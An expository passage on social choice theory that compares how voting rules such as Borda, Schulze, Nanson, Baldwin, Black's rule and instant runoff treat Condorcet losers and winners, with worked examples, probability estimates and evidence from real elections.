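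A Condorcet loser beats no one, so it cannot be part of a cycle of victories. Ranked pairs therefore keeps every victory over the loser and puts the loser last. Under Schulze's method, every path from the loser starts with a negative margin, while every rival has a direct path to the loser with a positive margin, so the loser is again last. The same reasoning in reverse puts a Condorcet winner first under both methods.

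Both rules also meet "group above group". No member of the losing group beats a member of the winning group, so a winning-group member's victory over a losing-group member can't be part of a cycle, and ranked pairs keeps it. Any path from the losing group to the winning group has a negative margin where it crosses between them.

Schulze describes the method as a slight modification of minimax and reports simulations by Wright in which the two agreed almost 99 percent of the time. They disagree on the nine-voter election, where Schulze's method ties a, b and c and puts d last. By Schulze's count in October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over four million members in total use the method, including the software project Debian, whose members adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16.

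When there are ties, the comparisons in Schulze's method do not always form a ranking. In the two-voter election with the ballots xyz and yzx, the method puts y above z but leaves x level with both. One way to get a ranking is to put every candidate with nobody above it in first place, then repeat with the remaining candidates for the next place. This puts x and y first and z last, as the strong condition requires. Schulze also describes a tie-breaking procedure that produces a complete order. Ranked pairs needs a convention for equal margins, because the order in which it considers the victories can affect the result. If several rankings are possible, a group can treat them like tied Kemeny rankings.

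### When ties and cycles occur together

Read in these ways, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method always put the unbeaten candidates at the top, but they sometimes also put candidates who have lost a pairwise contest there, as in the earlier six-voter election. In that election, candidate d ties with everyone, while a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by equal margins, so the strong condition requires d alone at the top.

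- **Kemeny's rule:** The best orders for the other three are abc, bca and cab, and d can stand anywhere in them without adding disagreements. This gives 12 equally good rankings, and each of the four candidates is first in some of them.
- **Ranked pairs:** The rule has to discard one of three equal victories. Depending on which one it discards, a, b or c can come first, and so can d.
- **Schulze's method:** The paths between a, b and c are equally strong in both directions, and the strongest paths to and from d all have a strength of 0. All four candidates tie.

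The margins in the cycle can differ. If one victory is narrower than the other two, all three rules overrule it, and the candidate who lost that contest shares first place with d.

This problem requires a cycle as well as a tie. If the victories contain no cycle, at least one ranking agrees with all of them. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs then return all such rankings and no others, so a beaten candidate is never first and every unbeaten candidate is first in at least one. Schulze's method also puts each beaten candidate below any candidate that beat it. All three rules therefore meet the strong condition in every election without a cycle. They also meet it in every election with three candidates, because a cycle of three leaves nobody unbeaten, and in every election without ties, because the weak and strong conditions are then equivalent.

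When there are unbeaten candidates and no cycles, Kemeny's rule chooses exactly the unbeaten candidates. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* says that it does so whenever there are unbeaten candidates, but the six-voter election is a counterexample.

Young and Levenglick would accept the result, since they hold that a candidate who ties with everyone is neither better nor worse than anyone else and so should be able to stand anywhere in the ranking. Schulze has a different reason to accept it, which is that his method, like Kemeny's rule, has reversal symmetry. A rule with this property cannot choose d alone both before and after every ballot is reversed.

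### The procedures side by side

The summary table also covers several procedures that eliminate candidates or combine two rules. Nanson's and Baldwin's procedures eliminate candidates by Borda score, and instant runoff eliminates them by number of first places. A two-round runoff holds a final contest between the two candidates with the most first places. The elimination procedures rank candidates from the last one left to the first eliminated. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, then ranks the other candidates by Borda score. In the running example, Nanson's procedure ties the Condorcet loser with b, and the other four procedures rank the loser second.

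Felsenthal's review covers ten of the procedures in the table, counting plurality separately from the other scoring rules. Its entries on whether each procedure can fail to elect a Condorcet winner or can elect a Condorcet loser all agree with those below. Felsenthal also warns that Nanson's procedure may not choose exactly the unbeaten candidates. The review calls that requirement the weak condition and uses "strong" for the one Gärdenfors called weak. The entry for the other scoring rules relies on the result, restated by Doi and Nakamura, that Borda's rule is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser.

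The answers allow for any number of candidates and voters, with strict ballots. "First" includes a tie for first place, and "last" means alone in last place.

| Rule | Meets the weak condition? | Meets the strong condition? | Can the loser be first? | Is the loser always last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's rule | No | No | No | No |
| Plurality | No | No | Yes | No |
| Other scoring rules | No | No | Yes | No |
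| Copeland's rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Llull's version of Copeland's rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dodgson's rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weak Dodgson | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kemeny's rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Schulze's method | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nanson's procedure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Baldwin's procedure | Yes | No | No | No |
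| Black's rule | Yes | No | No | No |
| Instant runoff | No | No | No | No |
| Two-round runoff | No | No | No | No |

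## Elimination and combined procedures

Some procedures use Borda scores and still guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules eliminate low-scoring candidates and recalculate the scores. Black's rule tests for a Condorcet winner before using the scores. None of the three guarantees that a Condorcet loser is alone in last place.

### Dropping low scorers and counting again

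In the *Method Proposed* section of his 1882 paper, Nanson tells the counters to add up the points as Borda did and then "reject all who have not more than the average number of votes polled". They rescore the ballots as if the rejected candidates had never stood, and repeat. Baldwin's rule, from 1926, drops only the lowest scorer in each round, or all the lowest scorers if several tie. Gärdenfors calls the same procedure the "elimination Borda function". When used to rank candidates, both rules place a candidate higher the longer it survives, and candidates eliminated in the same round tie.

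In the running example, with three abc ballots and two cab, the Borda scores are 8 for a, 4 for c and 3 for b, and the average is 5. Nanson's rule drops b and c together, so a comes first and the other two tie. Baldwin's rule drops only b. In the next round a beats c by 3 to 2, so the ranking is a, c, b.

Both rules always put a Condorcet winner alone in first place. As shown earlier, such a candidate scores above the average, so neither rule drops it in the first round. It still beats everyone who remains, so the same reasoning applies in every later round until it is the only one left.

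Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, consider procedures that decide each elimination from the current Borda scores alone and always drop at least the lowest scorers. They show that such a procedure always elects a Condorcet winner if and only if it never drops anyone above the average. In one of their examples, two xyz ballots and one yzx give x and y 4 points each and z 1 point, and one xzy ballot and two yxz give the same scores. But x is the Condorcet winner in the first election and y in the second, so a procedure that uses only the scores can't safely drop either. Goto and Nakada prove that any candidate above the average could be the Condorcet winner in some election with the same scores. Nanson's rule therefore drops as many candidates as the guarantee allows, and Baldwin's drops as few as a procedure of this kind can.

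A drawback of rescoring is that ballots that cancel out in one round may not cancel out in the next. Goto and Nakada give an example with two groups of voters. The first has three abc ballots, two bca and one cab. Candidates a and b have 7 points each and c has 4, so c drops out, and a then beats b by 4 to 2. The second group has four ballots each of bac, cba and acb, which give every candidate 12 points. When the groups vote together, c again drops out first, but b now beats a by 10 to 8. Adding a group whose own result is a complete tie has reversed the top two. That can't happen under Borda's rule, because adding the same number of points to every candidate leaves the differences between their scores unchanged.

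*Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, by Narodytska, Walsh and Xia, reports that the two rules were used at the University of Melbourne between 1926 and 1982, at the University of Adelaide from 1968, and in Michigan in the 1920s. The Michigan elections were municipal elections in Marquette, which repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was so complicated. The paper also proves that finding one insincere ballot that would make a chosen candidate win is NP-complete under either rule, while it is easy under Borda's rule. This difficulty gives little protection when there are few candidates, since with four there are only 24 ballots to try.

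### Where the Condorcet loser ends up

Baldwin's rule ranks c second in the running example for the same reason Borda's rule does. Candidate b lost to a by 5 to 0, so it has the lowest score and is eliminated first, despite beating c. In the earlier election with 24 voters and ten candidates, the eight b candidates tie for the lowest score and are eliminated together, so c again comes second, even though it loses all nine of its contests.

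Nanson's rule always eliminates a Condorcet loser in the first round, because the loser's Borda score is below the average. It may eliminate other candidates in the same round, and they then tie with the loser for last place. In the ten-candidate election, only a scores above the average, so the other nine tie for last.

Descriptions of Nanson's rule differ on whether a candidate with exactly the average score is eliminated. In Borda's own example with 21 voters, C has 26 points, B has 21 and A, the Condorcet loser, has 16, so B is exactly at the average. Under Nanson's wording, B is eliminated along with A, and the two tie for last. Narodytska and colleagues describe the rule as eliminating only candidates below the average. B then survives to a second round, and the ranking is C, B, A. Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules*, call this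 description a common error, while Goto and Nakada treat it as a separate rule, the strict Nanson rule. A group that adopts "Nanson's rule" should specify which version it means.

Even when the loser comes last, the order of the other candidates can contradict the pairwise contests. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abcd and two rank them cdab. The majority order is a, b, c, d, but the Borda scores are 11 for a, 9 for c, 6 for b and 4 for d. Baldwin's rule drops d, then b, then c, while Nanson's rule drops b and d in the first round, so both rank c above b.

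Using the procedure only to pick a winner, then repeating it among the remaining candidates for each lower place, as suggested earlier for minimax, solves both problems. In the election just described, a takes first place. Among the remaining three, b beats both c and d by 3 to 2 and takes second, and c then beats d for third. Under Nanson's, Baldwin's or Black's rule, a Condorcet loser can't win or tie for first while anyone else remains, so this method always leaves it alone in last place.

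### Unbeaten candidates

Gärdenfors noted that dropping the lowest scorers keeps every unbeaten candidate at the top but sometimes leaves others there too. An unbeaten candidate has no negative margins, so its score is never below the average of the remaining candidates. If the scores differ, the lowest scorers must therefore be other candidates, and they are dropped. If the scores are all equal, the procedure stops and all remaining candidates tie for first, including any who have lost a contest.

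Felsenthal and Nurmi discuss an election with six voters and five candidates in which the rules come apart:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 1 | a, d, b, c, e |
| 1 | a, d, e, b, c |
| 1 | b, c, e, d, a |
| 2 | c, e, d, b, a |

Candidate a is first on three ballots and last on three, so it ties with every other candidate. Among the others, b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 4 to 2, and c beats e by 5 to 1. Only a is unbeaten, so the strong condition requires it to be ranked first alone. The Borda scores are 14 for c, 12 each for a, b and d, and 10 for e, with an average of 12.

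Baldwin's rule drops e. The other four then have 9 points each, so candidate a ties for first with three candidates who have each lost a pairwise contest. Nanson's rule drops everyone except c, so it elects c, who lost to b, over candidate a, the only one who lost to nobody.

The two rules also differ in how they treat Barberà and Bossert's intermediate winners (unbeaten, with at least one victory) and intermediate losers (winless, with at least one defeat). Goto and Nakada show that Baldwin's rule always puts the intermediate winners at the top, while Nanson's always puts the intermediate losers in the bottom group. The strict Nanson rule does both.

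These results assume that all candidates tied for the lowest score are eliminated together. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a tie-break to eliminate one at a time, which can eliminate an unbeaten candidate. In the earlier six-voter election, d ties with everyone and a, b and c form a cycle. All four candidates have the same Borda score, so a tie-break could eliminate d first.

### Black's rule

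The economist Duncan Black proposed in 1958 electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. This procedure satisfies the weak condition by definition. A Condorcet loser can't come first, because it can never be a Condorcet winner or a Borda winner.

Black described how to choose a winner, but not how to rank the other candidates when a Condorcet winner exists. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, accept any order below the winner and mention two natural ones. The first ranks the other candidates by Borda score, which gives a, c, b in the running example and puts the Condorcet loser, c, second. The second ties all the other candidates, so b and c share second place.

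Black's rule fails the strong condition because it first checks only for a candidate who beats all the others, and overlooks candidates who are unbeaten but tied. With the ballots xyz and yzx, x and y are both unbeaten, but neither beats everyone, so the rule uses Borda scores. These are 3 for y, 2 for x and 1 for z, so y wins alone. In the five-candidate election above, Black's rule elects c, as Nanson's does.

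Black's rule can also switch abruptly from one principle to the other. In the ten-candidate election with every ballot reversed, c wins every contest by 13 to 11, so Black's rule ranks it first, although Borda's rule ranks it ninth. If one of the voters who put c first moves it to last, all of c's contests become 12 to 12 ties. Each of the eight b candidates loses to another b candidate, so there is no Condorcet winner and the Borda scores decide. Each b candidate has 120 points, c has 108 and a has 12. The change to one ballot moves c from first place to ninth, although c is still the only unbeaten candidate.

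Barberà and Bossert quote an old complaint by Young and Levenglick that Black's proposal is "somewhat ad hoc", because it joins two methods without first asking what properties an election should have. They answer with four axioms that only Black's rule satisfies, whatever order it uses below a Condorcet winner. The first is Gärdenfors's weak condition, under another name. The other three apply only when there is no Condorcet winner:

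- **Quasi-majoritarianism** covers pairs x and y that are easy to compare, because other candidates stand between them only on ballots that favour the same one of the two. Each ballot then counts one for whichever it ranks higher, plus one for every candidate in between, and the larger total decides.
- **Pairwise compensation** concerns two ballots that rank x and y in opposite orders, each with someone in between. If x moves one place towards y on both ballots, the collective ranking of x and y must not change.
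- **Independence of top augmentations** says that adding new candidates whom every voter ranks above all the old ones must not change the order of the old ones, as long as there is still no Condorcet winner.

The proof reduces the comparison of any two candidates x and y to a simpler case. Each compensating move removes one candidate from between x and y on a ballot that favours x, and one on a ballot that favours y. The moves are repeated until no candidates remain between x and y on one of these two groups of ballots, and the pair can then be ranked by quasi-majoritarianism. The resulting order is Borda's, because a ballot that ranks x above y with g candidates in between gives x a lead of 1 + g points. The third axiom is needed because the moves might create a Condorcet winner, and the other two axioms would then no longer apply. Adding a cycle of new candidates at the top of the ballots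 prevents this.

Without the restriction to elections that lack a Condorcet winner, the first two axioms in the list are enough to characterize Borda's rule. In the running example, the comparison of b and c is already easy. Three ballots rank b directly above c, for a total of 3, and two rank c above b with a in between, for a total of 4. Someone who rejects c's second place must therefore reject quasi-majoritarianism, at least for elections with a Condorcet winner. The axioms for Black's rule apply quasi-majoritarianism only to elections without a Condorcet winner, so they allow either order of b and c.

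### Instant runoff and two-round voting

Instant runoff repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the remaining candidate ranked highest on it. Two-round voting keeps only the two candidates with the most first places, unless one has a majority in the first round. Felsenthal and Nurmi report that 40 countries elect their presidents in two rounds, among them France, Brazil and Finland. With three candidates and no ties for elimination, the two procedures elect the same candidate if voters don't change their minds between rounds.

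Neither procedure can elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner must either beat the other finalist or have a majority of first places, and a Condorcet loser can do neither. But a Condorcet loser can reach the final and come second. In the running example, where c is the Condorcet loser, a has three first places, c has two and b has none, so b is eliminated, a beats c, and the ranking is a, c, b.

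Unlike the Borda-based eliminations, these procedures can also drop a Condorcet winner. Take nine voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 3 | c, b, a |
| 2 | b, a, c |

Candidate b beats a by 5 to 4 and c by 6 to 3, and a beats c by 6 to 3, so the majority order is b, a, c. But b has only two first places and drops out first, and a then beats c in the final. The elimination ranking is a, c, b, which puts the Condorcet winner last and the Condorcet loser second. The Borda scores are 11 for b, 10 for a and 6 for c, so Borda's, Nanson's, Baldwin's and Black's rules all give the majority order.

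Alaska's special election of August 2022, which used instant runoff, followed this pattern. Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner, had fewer first-place votes than Mary Peltola or Sarah Palin and was eliminated. Peltola then beat Palin, the Condorcet loser, who finished second.

Instant runoff can also separate candidates who tie in their pairwise contests. Goto and Nakada's example has two abc ballots, two cba, one bac and one cab. Every contest is a 3 to 3 tie, so the strong condition requires a three-way tie for first, and Borda produces one. Instant runoff eliminates b because it has only one first place, while a has two and c has three.

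### When extra support makes a winner lose

Under Borda's rule, a voter who moves a candidate up can only help it, because its score rises and nobody else's does. Elimination loses this property, which is called monotonicity. Felsenthal and Nurmi illustrate the failure with an example that Fishburn published in 1977. It has 20 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 8 | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, b, a |
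| 5 | c, a, b |
| 5 | b, c, a |

The Borda scores are 21 for a, 20 for b and 19 for c. Baldwin's rule eliminates c, and a then beats b by 13 to 7 and wins. Now suppose the two cba voters come to prefer a to b and change their ballots to cab. The scores become 23 for a, 18 for b and 19 for c, so b is eliminated instead, and c beats a in the final by 12 to 8. The two voters ranked a higher, but a lost because their change also eliminated b, the rival it could beat.

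New voters can also make their own favourite lose by voting. With five abc ballots, four bca and four cab, Baldwin's rule eliminates c and elects a. If two more voters cast the ballot acb, the rule eliminates b instead, and c beats a by 8 to 7.

None of this can happen to a Condorcet winner, because it remains one when it gains support. Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that Nanson's rule never fails in this way with three candidates. Nanson helps explain why under the heading *Condorcet's Theoretical Method*, where he notes that with three candidates his rule gives the same result as Condorcet's method, which sets aside the narrowest victory in a cycle. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a by the smallest margin of the three. Then a's victory is larger than its defeat, so a scores above average, and c's defeat is larger than its victory, so c scores below average and drops out. Candidate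 b either drops out too or loses to a in the next round. The winner is the candidate with the smallest defeat, as under minimax, and extra support for a can't make its defeat larger or anyone else's smaller.

With four candidates the protection disappears. One of Felsenthal and Nurmi's elections has 43 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 13 | c, a, d, b |
| 9 | a, b, d, c |
| 9 | b, d, c, a |
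| 5 | a, c, b, d |
| 5 | b, a, c, d |
| 2 | a, c, d, b |

The scores are 84 for a, 67 for c, 65 for b and 42 for d, and the average is 64.5. Nanson's rule drops d. In the next round only a is above the average, so a wins. If the five bacd voters move a to the top, b falls to 60 points and drops out along with d, and c then beats a by 22 to 21. Baldwin's rule elects c before and after the change. Felsenthal and Nurmi also construct elections in which Baldwin's rule fails and Nanson's doesn't, so neither rule is always safer with four or more candidates.

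Smaoui, Lepelley and Moyouwou (2016), in *Borda elimination rule and monotonicity paradoxes in three-candidate elections*, calculated how often such failures are possible. They assumed that every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Felsenthal and Nurmi quote their figures for very large electorates, together with separate figures by Gehrlein and Lepelley for elections in which some voters would do better to stay at home:

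| Procedure | Changed ballots can backfire | Voting can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin's rule | 4.40% | 2.43% |
| Two-round voting | 5.74% | 4.08% |
| Dropping the candidate with the most last places | 11.65% | 4.25% |

The middle column also includes the opposite failure, in which a losing candidate could win by losing support. It counts elections in which some change of ballots would cause a failure, whether or not anyone makes that change. The assumption about voters is artificial and makes cycles more common than they are in political elections. Under this assumption, 93.75 percent of elections have a Condorcet winner. The overall risk is small because Baldwin's rule can fail only in the other 6.25 percent, where the three candidates form a cycle, but it is vulnerable in about 70 percent of those.

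Lepelley and Smaoui compared the two ways of eliminating candidates for scoring rules in general. With three candidates, dropping everyone at or below the average can reduce monotonicity failures, but it also makes the rules elect a Condorcet winner less often. Nanson's rule, which uses Borda's points, avoids that trade-off because it always elects the Condorcet winner. Felsenthal and Nurmi regard monotonicity failure as the most serious defect in a voting procedure and suggest that it may be enough to reject one. By that standard, Nanson's rule is acceptable for three candidates, Baldwin's and instant runoff are not, and none is acceptable for four.

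## How often it happens

Researchers have calculated with random ballots and examined real ones to estimate how often a Condorcet loser finishes near the top. Their estimates vary widely, partly because they counted different events.

### Three events with similar names

A strong Borda paradox occurs when a rule elects the Condorcet loser. A strict Borda paradox occurs when the rule also ranks the Condorcet winner last, which with three candidates exactly reverses the majority order. Diss and Tlidi point out that every scoring rule except Borda's can produce both paradoxes.

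Borda's example with 21 voters is a strict paradox under plurality. The altered version that Doi and Nakamura print is strong but not strict, because the Condorcet winner comes second.

In the remaining case, the Condorcet loser comes second. Kamwa (2019), in *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect*, uses "weak Borda paradox" for any result in which the Condorcet loser isn't last. The "weak Borda effect" of Colman and Pountney (1978) is different. It occurs when the winning candidate loses its pairwise contest with exactly one rival, which happens in every three-candidate cycle, even though such a cycle has no Condorcet loser.

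### Two ways to draw random ballots

Most calculations assume either impartial culture or impartial anonymous culture. Under impartial culture, each voter independently picks an order of the candidates, with every order equally likely. Under impartial anonymous culture, only the number of voters who pick each order matters, and every possible set of these numbers is equally likely.

The two assumptions give different probabilities even with two voters and three candidates. There are 36 pairs of ballots, and the voters agree completely in six of them, so impartial culture gives full agreement a probability of 1/6. There are only 21 divisions of the voters among the six possible orders. Both voters have the same order in six of these divisions and different orders in the other 15, so the second assumption gives full agreement a higher probability of 6/21, or 2/7.

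Neither assumption resembles a real electorate. Under impartial culture, close to a sixth of a million voters would hold each preference order, and a typical pairwise margin would be only about a thousand votes. Treating all divisions of the voters as equally likely allows more lopsided results, but leaves out parties, ideology and any reason for one candidate to be more popular than another. Both assumptions produce far more cycles than political elections do. In very large electorates with three candidates, 8.8 percent of elections have a cycle under impartial culture and 6.25 percent when all divisions are equally likely. Because the assumptions are unrealistic, the calculations are mainly useful for comparing rules.

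### How often a scoring rule elects the loser

For a small group, such as seven voters choosing among three candidates by plurality under impartial culture, we can find the probability by counting. A Condorcet loser x can have at most three first places, since four would be a majority. To win alone, x needs three first places and each rival must have two. It must also be last on the other four ballots, or it would win a pairwise contest. There are 210 ways to distribute the first places among the voters, eight ways for x's three supporters to order the other two candidates, and three candidates who could be x. A Condorcet loser therefore wins alone in 5,040 of the 279,936 possible combinations of ballots, or 1.8 percent.

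Kamwa notes that Colman and Pountney reported the same figure. They found that the event is impossible with eight voters and has a 2.9 percent probability with 301.

Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes (2000) calculated the probability for other scoring rules. The middle column below gives their results for 101 voters, as Doi and Nakamura reproduce them. The last column gives Kamwa's results for very large electorates, converted to count only elections that have a Condorcet loser, as the middle column does. As before, s is the value of a second place when a first place is worth 1.

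| s | 101 voters (Lepelley and colleagues) | Very large electorate, equally likely divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 (antiplurality) | 4.5% | 3.1% |

The probability of electing a candidate who loses every pairwise contest rises steadily as a scoring rule's points move away from Borda's in either direction. A rule close to Borda's therefore elects such a candidate much less often than plurality does, although no scoring rule other than Borda's is better than the rest in every election.

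Doi and Nakamura don't say which assumption the 101-voter figures use. From 0.1 to 0.4, the figures match Kamwa's results for impartial culture, which would put plurality and antiplurality at 3.7 percent. The table's higher figures for those two rules may come from counting ties for first place, which are fairly common under either rule with 101 voters.

### How often Borda's rule ranks the loser second

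Kamwa gives no figure for how often the Condorcet loser comes second under Borda's rule, but we can derive one from the published table. In very large electorates under impartial culture, the Borda winner loses a pairwise contest in 17.8 percent of elections and is the Condorcet winner in the other 82.2 percent. Since 91.2 percent of elections have a Condorcet winner, Borda's rule fails to put that candidate first in 9.0 percent of all elections. The Condorcet winner must come second in those elections, because Borda's rule never puts it last.

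Reversing every ballot turns these into elections in which the Condorcet loser comes second. Both assumptions give an election and its reversal the same probability, so this event is equally common:

| Assumption | Share of all elections | Share of elections with a Condorcet loser |
|---|---|---|
| Every ballot equally likely | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Every division equally likely | 8.3% | 8.9% |

Kamwa's figure of 17.8 percent is for the weak Borda effect, and about half of the cases it counts are cycles. The probability that the Condorcet loser comes second is therefore about half that figure.

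The event is less common in small groups. With five voters, it happens only with the ballots of the running example, or with the same ballots after the candidates are renamed. These account for 60 of the 7,776 possible combinations of ballots, or 0.8 percent, and for six of the 252 ways to divide the voters among the six rankings, or 2.4 percent.

Diss and Gori (2020), in *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences*, simulated a million elections for each case and checked the whole ranking against the majorities. With three candidates, 101 voters and equally likely divisions, Borda's ranking agreed with every majority in 76.0 percent of elections, compared with 51.3 percent for plurality. A cycle always counts as a disagreement. Borda's figure is close to the 77.1 percent that the calculation above gives for very large electorates, where 93.75 percent of elections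 have a majority order and Borda's rule reverses the top two in 8.3 percent of elections and the bottom two in another 8.3 percent.

Most of the majorities that Borda's rule overrides are narrow. With 51 voters, its ranking agreed with every majority in 75.5 percent of the simulated elections, and with every majority of at least 30 votes in 97.2 percent. Diss and Gori also prove that, with three candidates, Borda's rule never overrides a majority of more than two thirds. So if it ranks the Condorcet loser second, at least a third of the voters must prefer the loser to the candidate in last place.

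### When voters' rankings have a pattern

Kamwa and Valognes study what happens when three candidates fit one of three patterns, each of which rules out cycles:

- One candidate is never last. This is what happens on a left-right line, where nobody likes the middle candidate least.
- One candidate is never first. If residents rank a garden, a stadium and a nuclear plant by which they would most like near their homes, nobody puts the plant first.
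- One candidate is never in the middle, because every voter ranks it either first or last.

The effect on the Condorcet loser depends on which candidate it is.

| Pattern | The Condorcet loser is | It can win alone if | It is always alone in last place if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is never last | One of the other two | s < 1/2 | s = 1 |
| Someone is never first | That candidate | s > 1/2 | s ≤ 1/2 |
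| Someone is never first | One of the other two | Never | s = 1 |
| Someone is never in the middle | That candidate | s < 1/2 | s = 1 |
| Someone is never in the middle | One of the other two | s > 1/2 | s = 1/2 |

The running example, with three abc ballots and two cab, fits all three patterns. Candidate a is never last, b is never first, and c, the Condorcet loser, is never in the middle. Borda's rule still ranks c second, so none of the patterns is enough to prevent that result. The rule is certain to rank the loser last in only two of the five cases, when nobody ranks the loser first or when another candidate is never in the middle.

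A larger version of the example shows why antiplurality is the only scoring rule that always puts the loser last on a left-right line. If k + 1 voters cast the ballot abc and k cast cab, c loses both contests by one vote. But c gets k points and b gets (k + 1)s points, so c comes second whenever s is below k/(k + 1). With 21 voters, this happens for every s below 10/11.

Kamwa and Valognes use a seven-voter example for the same purpose, but it gives only a tie under Borda's rule (s = 1/2) and fails when s is larger. They also state that the loser never outscores the never-last candidate under any scoring rule, but their proof covers only s of at least 1/2, and the loser can win when s is smaller. When the loser is never in the middle, their summary table lists Borda's rule as the one that always puts it last, but the correct rule is antiplurality, as their proof shows.

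A pattern in the ballots doesn't necessarily make paradoxes rarer. The following table gives the probability that the Condorcet loser wins in a very large electorate, assuming every division that fits the pattern is equally likely. The top row again counts only elections with a Condorcet loser.

| Pattern | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.6% | 3.1% |
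| Someone is never last | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone is never first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Someone is never in the middle | 11.1% | 2.7% | 0 | 1.5% | 4.9% |

Plurality does worst when one candidate divides the voters. If between a third and a half of them rank this candidate first and everyone else ranks it last, it loses both pairwise contests but wins under plurality when its two opponents split the remaining first places evenly enough. Borda described this situation with his two exhausted athletes. *On the probability of observing Borda's paradox* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) likewise found that the paradox sometimes becomes more likely as voters' preferences become more coherent.

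A left-right line also does little to keep the loser out of second place under Borda's rule. Let p be the share of voters who rank the loser above its rival, the other outer candidate. Each of these voters gives the loser at most two points and the rival none, while each of the others gives the rival at least one point and the loser none. The loser can therefore finish ahead of the rival only if 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 1/3. It must also be below 1/2, because the loser loses to the rival. If every division is equally likely, the probability is the integral of 6(3p − 1)² over that range, which is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. Without the line, the figure was 8.9 percent of elections with a Condorcet loser.

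### Evidence from real ballots and surveys

Colman and Pountney used survey data on voters' rankings to study 261 three-candidate contests in the British general election of 1966. According to Kamwa, they found 15 (5.7 percent) in which the plurality winner would have lost to at least one rival in a pairwise contest. In very large electorates, the corresponding probability is 34.3 percent under impartial culture and 20.1 percent under equally likely divisions. On this evidence, the models greatly overstate how often plurality conflicts with the pairwise contests.

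The broadest source on Condorcet losers is Barbaro and Kurella's study of 253 national election surveys. Respondents rated how much they liked each party or candidate on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned more than 424,000 sets of ratings into rankings. They found a Condorcet loser in every election but one. Only five of the 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

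Barbaro and Kurella report that the Condorcet loser won the most votes in one of the 41 presidential elections in the data. This was Vicente Fox, in Mexico in 2000. The Condorcet winner, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, came third, so the order of the first three was a strict Borda paradox. The finding depends on a post-election survey of voters, and on the assumption that a respondent who rated only one of two candidates preferred that one. Barbaro and Kurella also cite a paper that reports a Borda paradox in polls on Iran's 2017 presidential election, and another that identifies Donald Trump as the apparent Condorcet loser in the United States in 2016.

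Condorcet losers can also do well in parliamentary elections. The Swiss People's Party won the largest share of the vote in 2011 although it was the Condorcet loser in the survey. In Germany in 2017, the AfD came third with 12.5 percent, ahead of three parties that would each have beaten it in a pairwise contest. In both countries, voters chose one party instead of ranking them all, so a party with committed supporters could do well even if most other voters would have ranked it last.

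Rankings from outside politics less often have a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers data that include Formula 1 races, the Tour de France and rankings of cities. Overall, 86 percent of its elections have a Condorcet winner, but only 37 percent of the city rankings do. Another 28 percent of the city rankings have an unbeaten candidate but no Condorcet winner, so the difference between Gärdenfors's weak and strong conditions matters much more there than in a national election.

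When there is a Condorcet winner, Borda's rule elects it in 88 percent of the elections in that collection and 77 percent of those from Formula 1. In the national surveys, 93.4 percent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of Borda's rule to 421 American ranked-choice elections and found that a candidate with a majority of first places rarely or never lost, depending on the version.

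Other kinds of weak winner also seem to be uncommon. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, studied how often instant runoff elects a candidate who is weakest by some other standard, such as Borda score. In most of their models of three-candidate elections, the probability was at most 5 percent. It was also usually low in real elections from Australia, Scotland and the United States.

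All these studies of real voters concentrate on who wins. There appears to be no published count of how often Borda's rule would have ranked the Condorcet loser second, and this can't be calculated from the figures for winners, because real ballots lack the symmetry that made the earlier calculation possible. But Sarah Palin, the Condorcet loser in the Alaska election described earlier, came second under instant runoff and would have come second under plurality too.

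## Whether the loser's high place is a fault

Ranking a Condorcet loser second is a fault only if the pairwise contests should decide the order. In the five-voter election, with three abc ballots and two cab, critics and defenders of Borda's rule agree that a should come first but disagree about the order of b and c. Three voters prefer b to c, but Borda's rule ranks c above b because the other two voters put a between them. Critics object that a has nothing to do with the choice between b and c, while defenders treat a's position as evidence of how strongly those two voters prefer c to b.

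### Arrow's independence condition

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the critics' complaint precise in 1951. Under his independence condition, the collective order of two candidates may depend only on how each voter orders those two. Borda's rule violates this condition. If the two cab voters move a to the bottom, making their ballots cba, b overtakes c by 5 points to 4, although no voter has changed how they order b and c.

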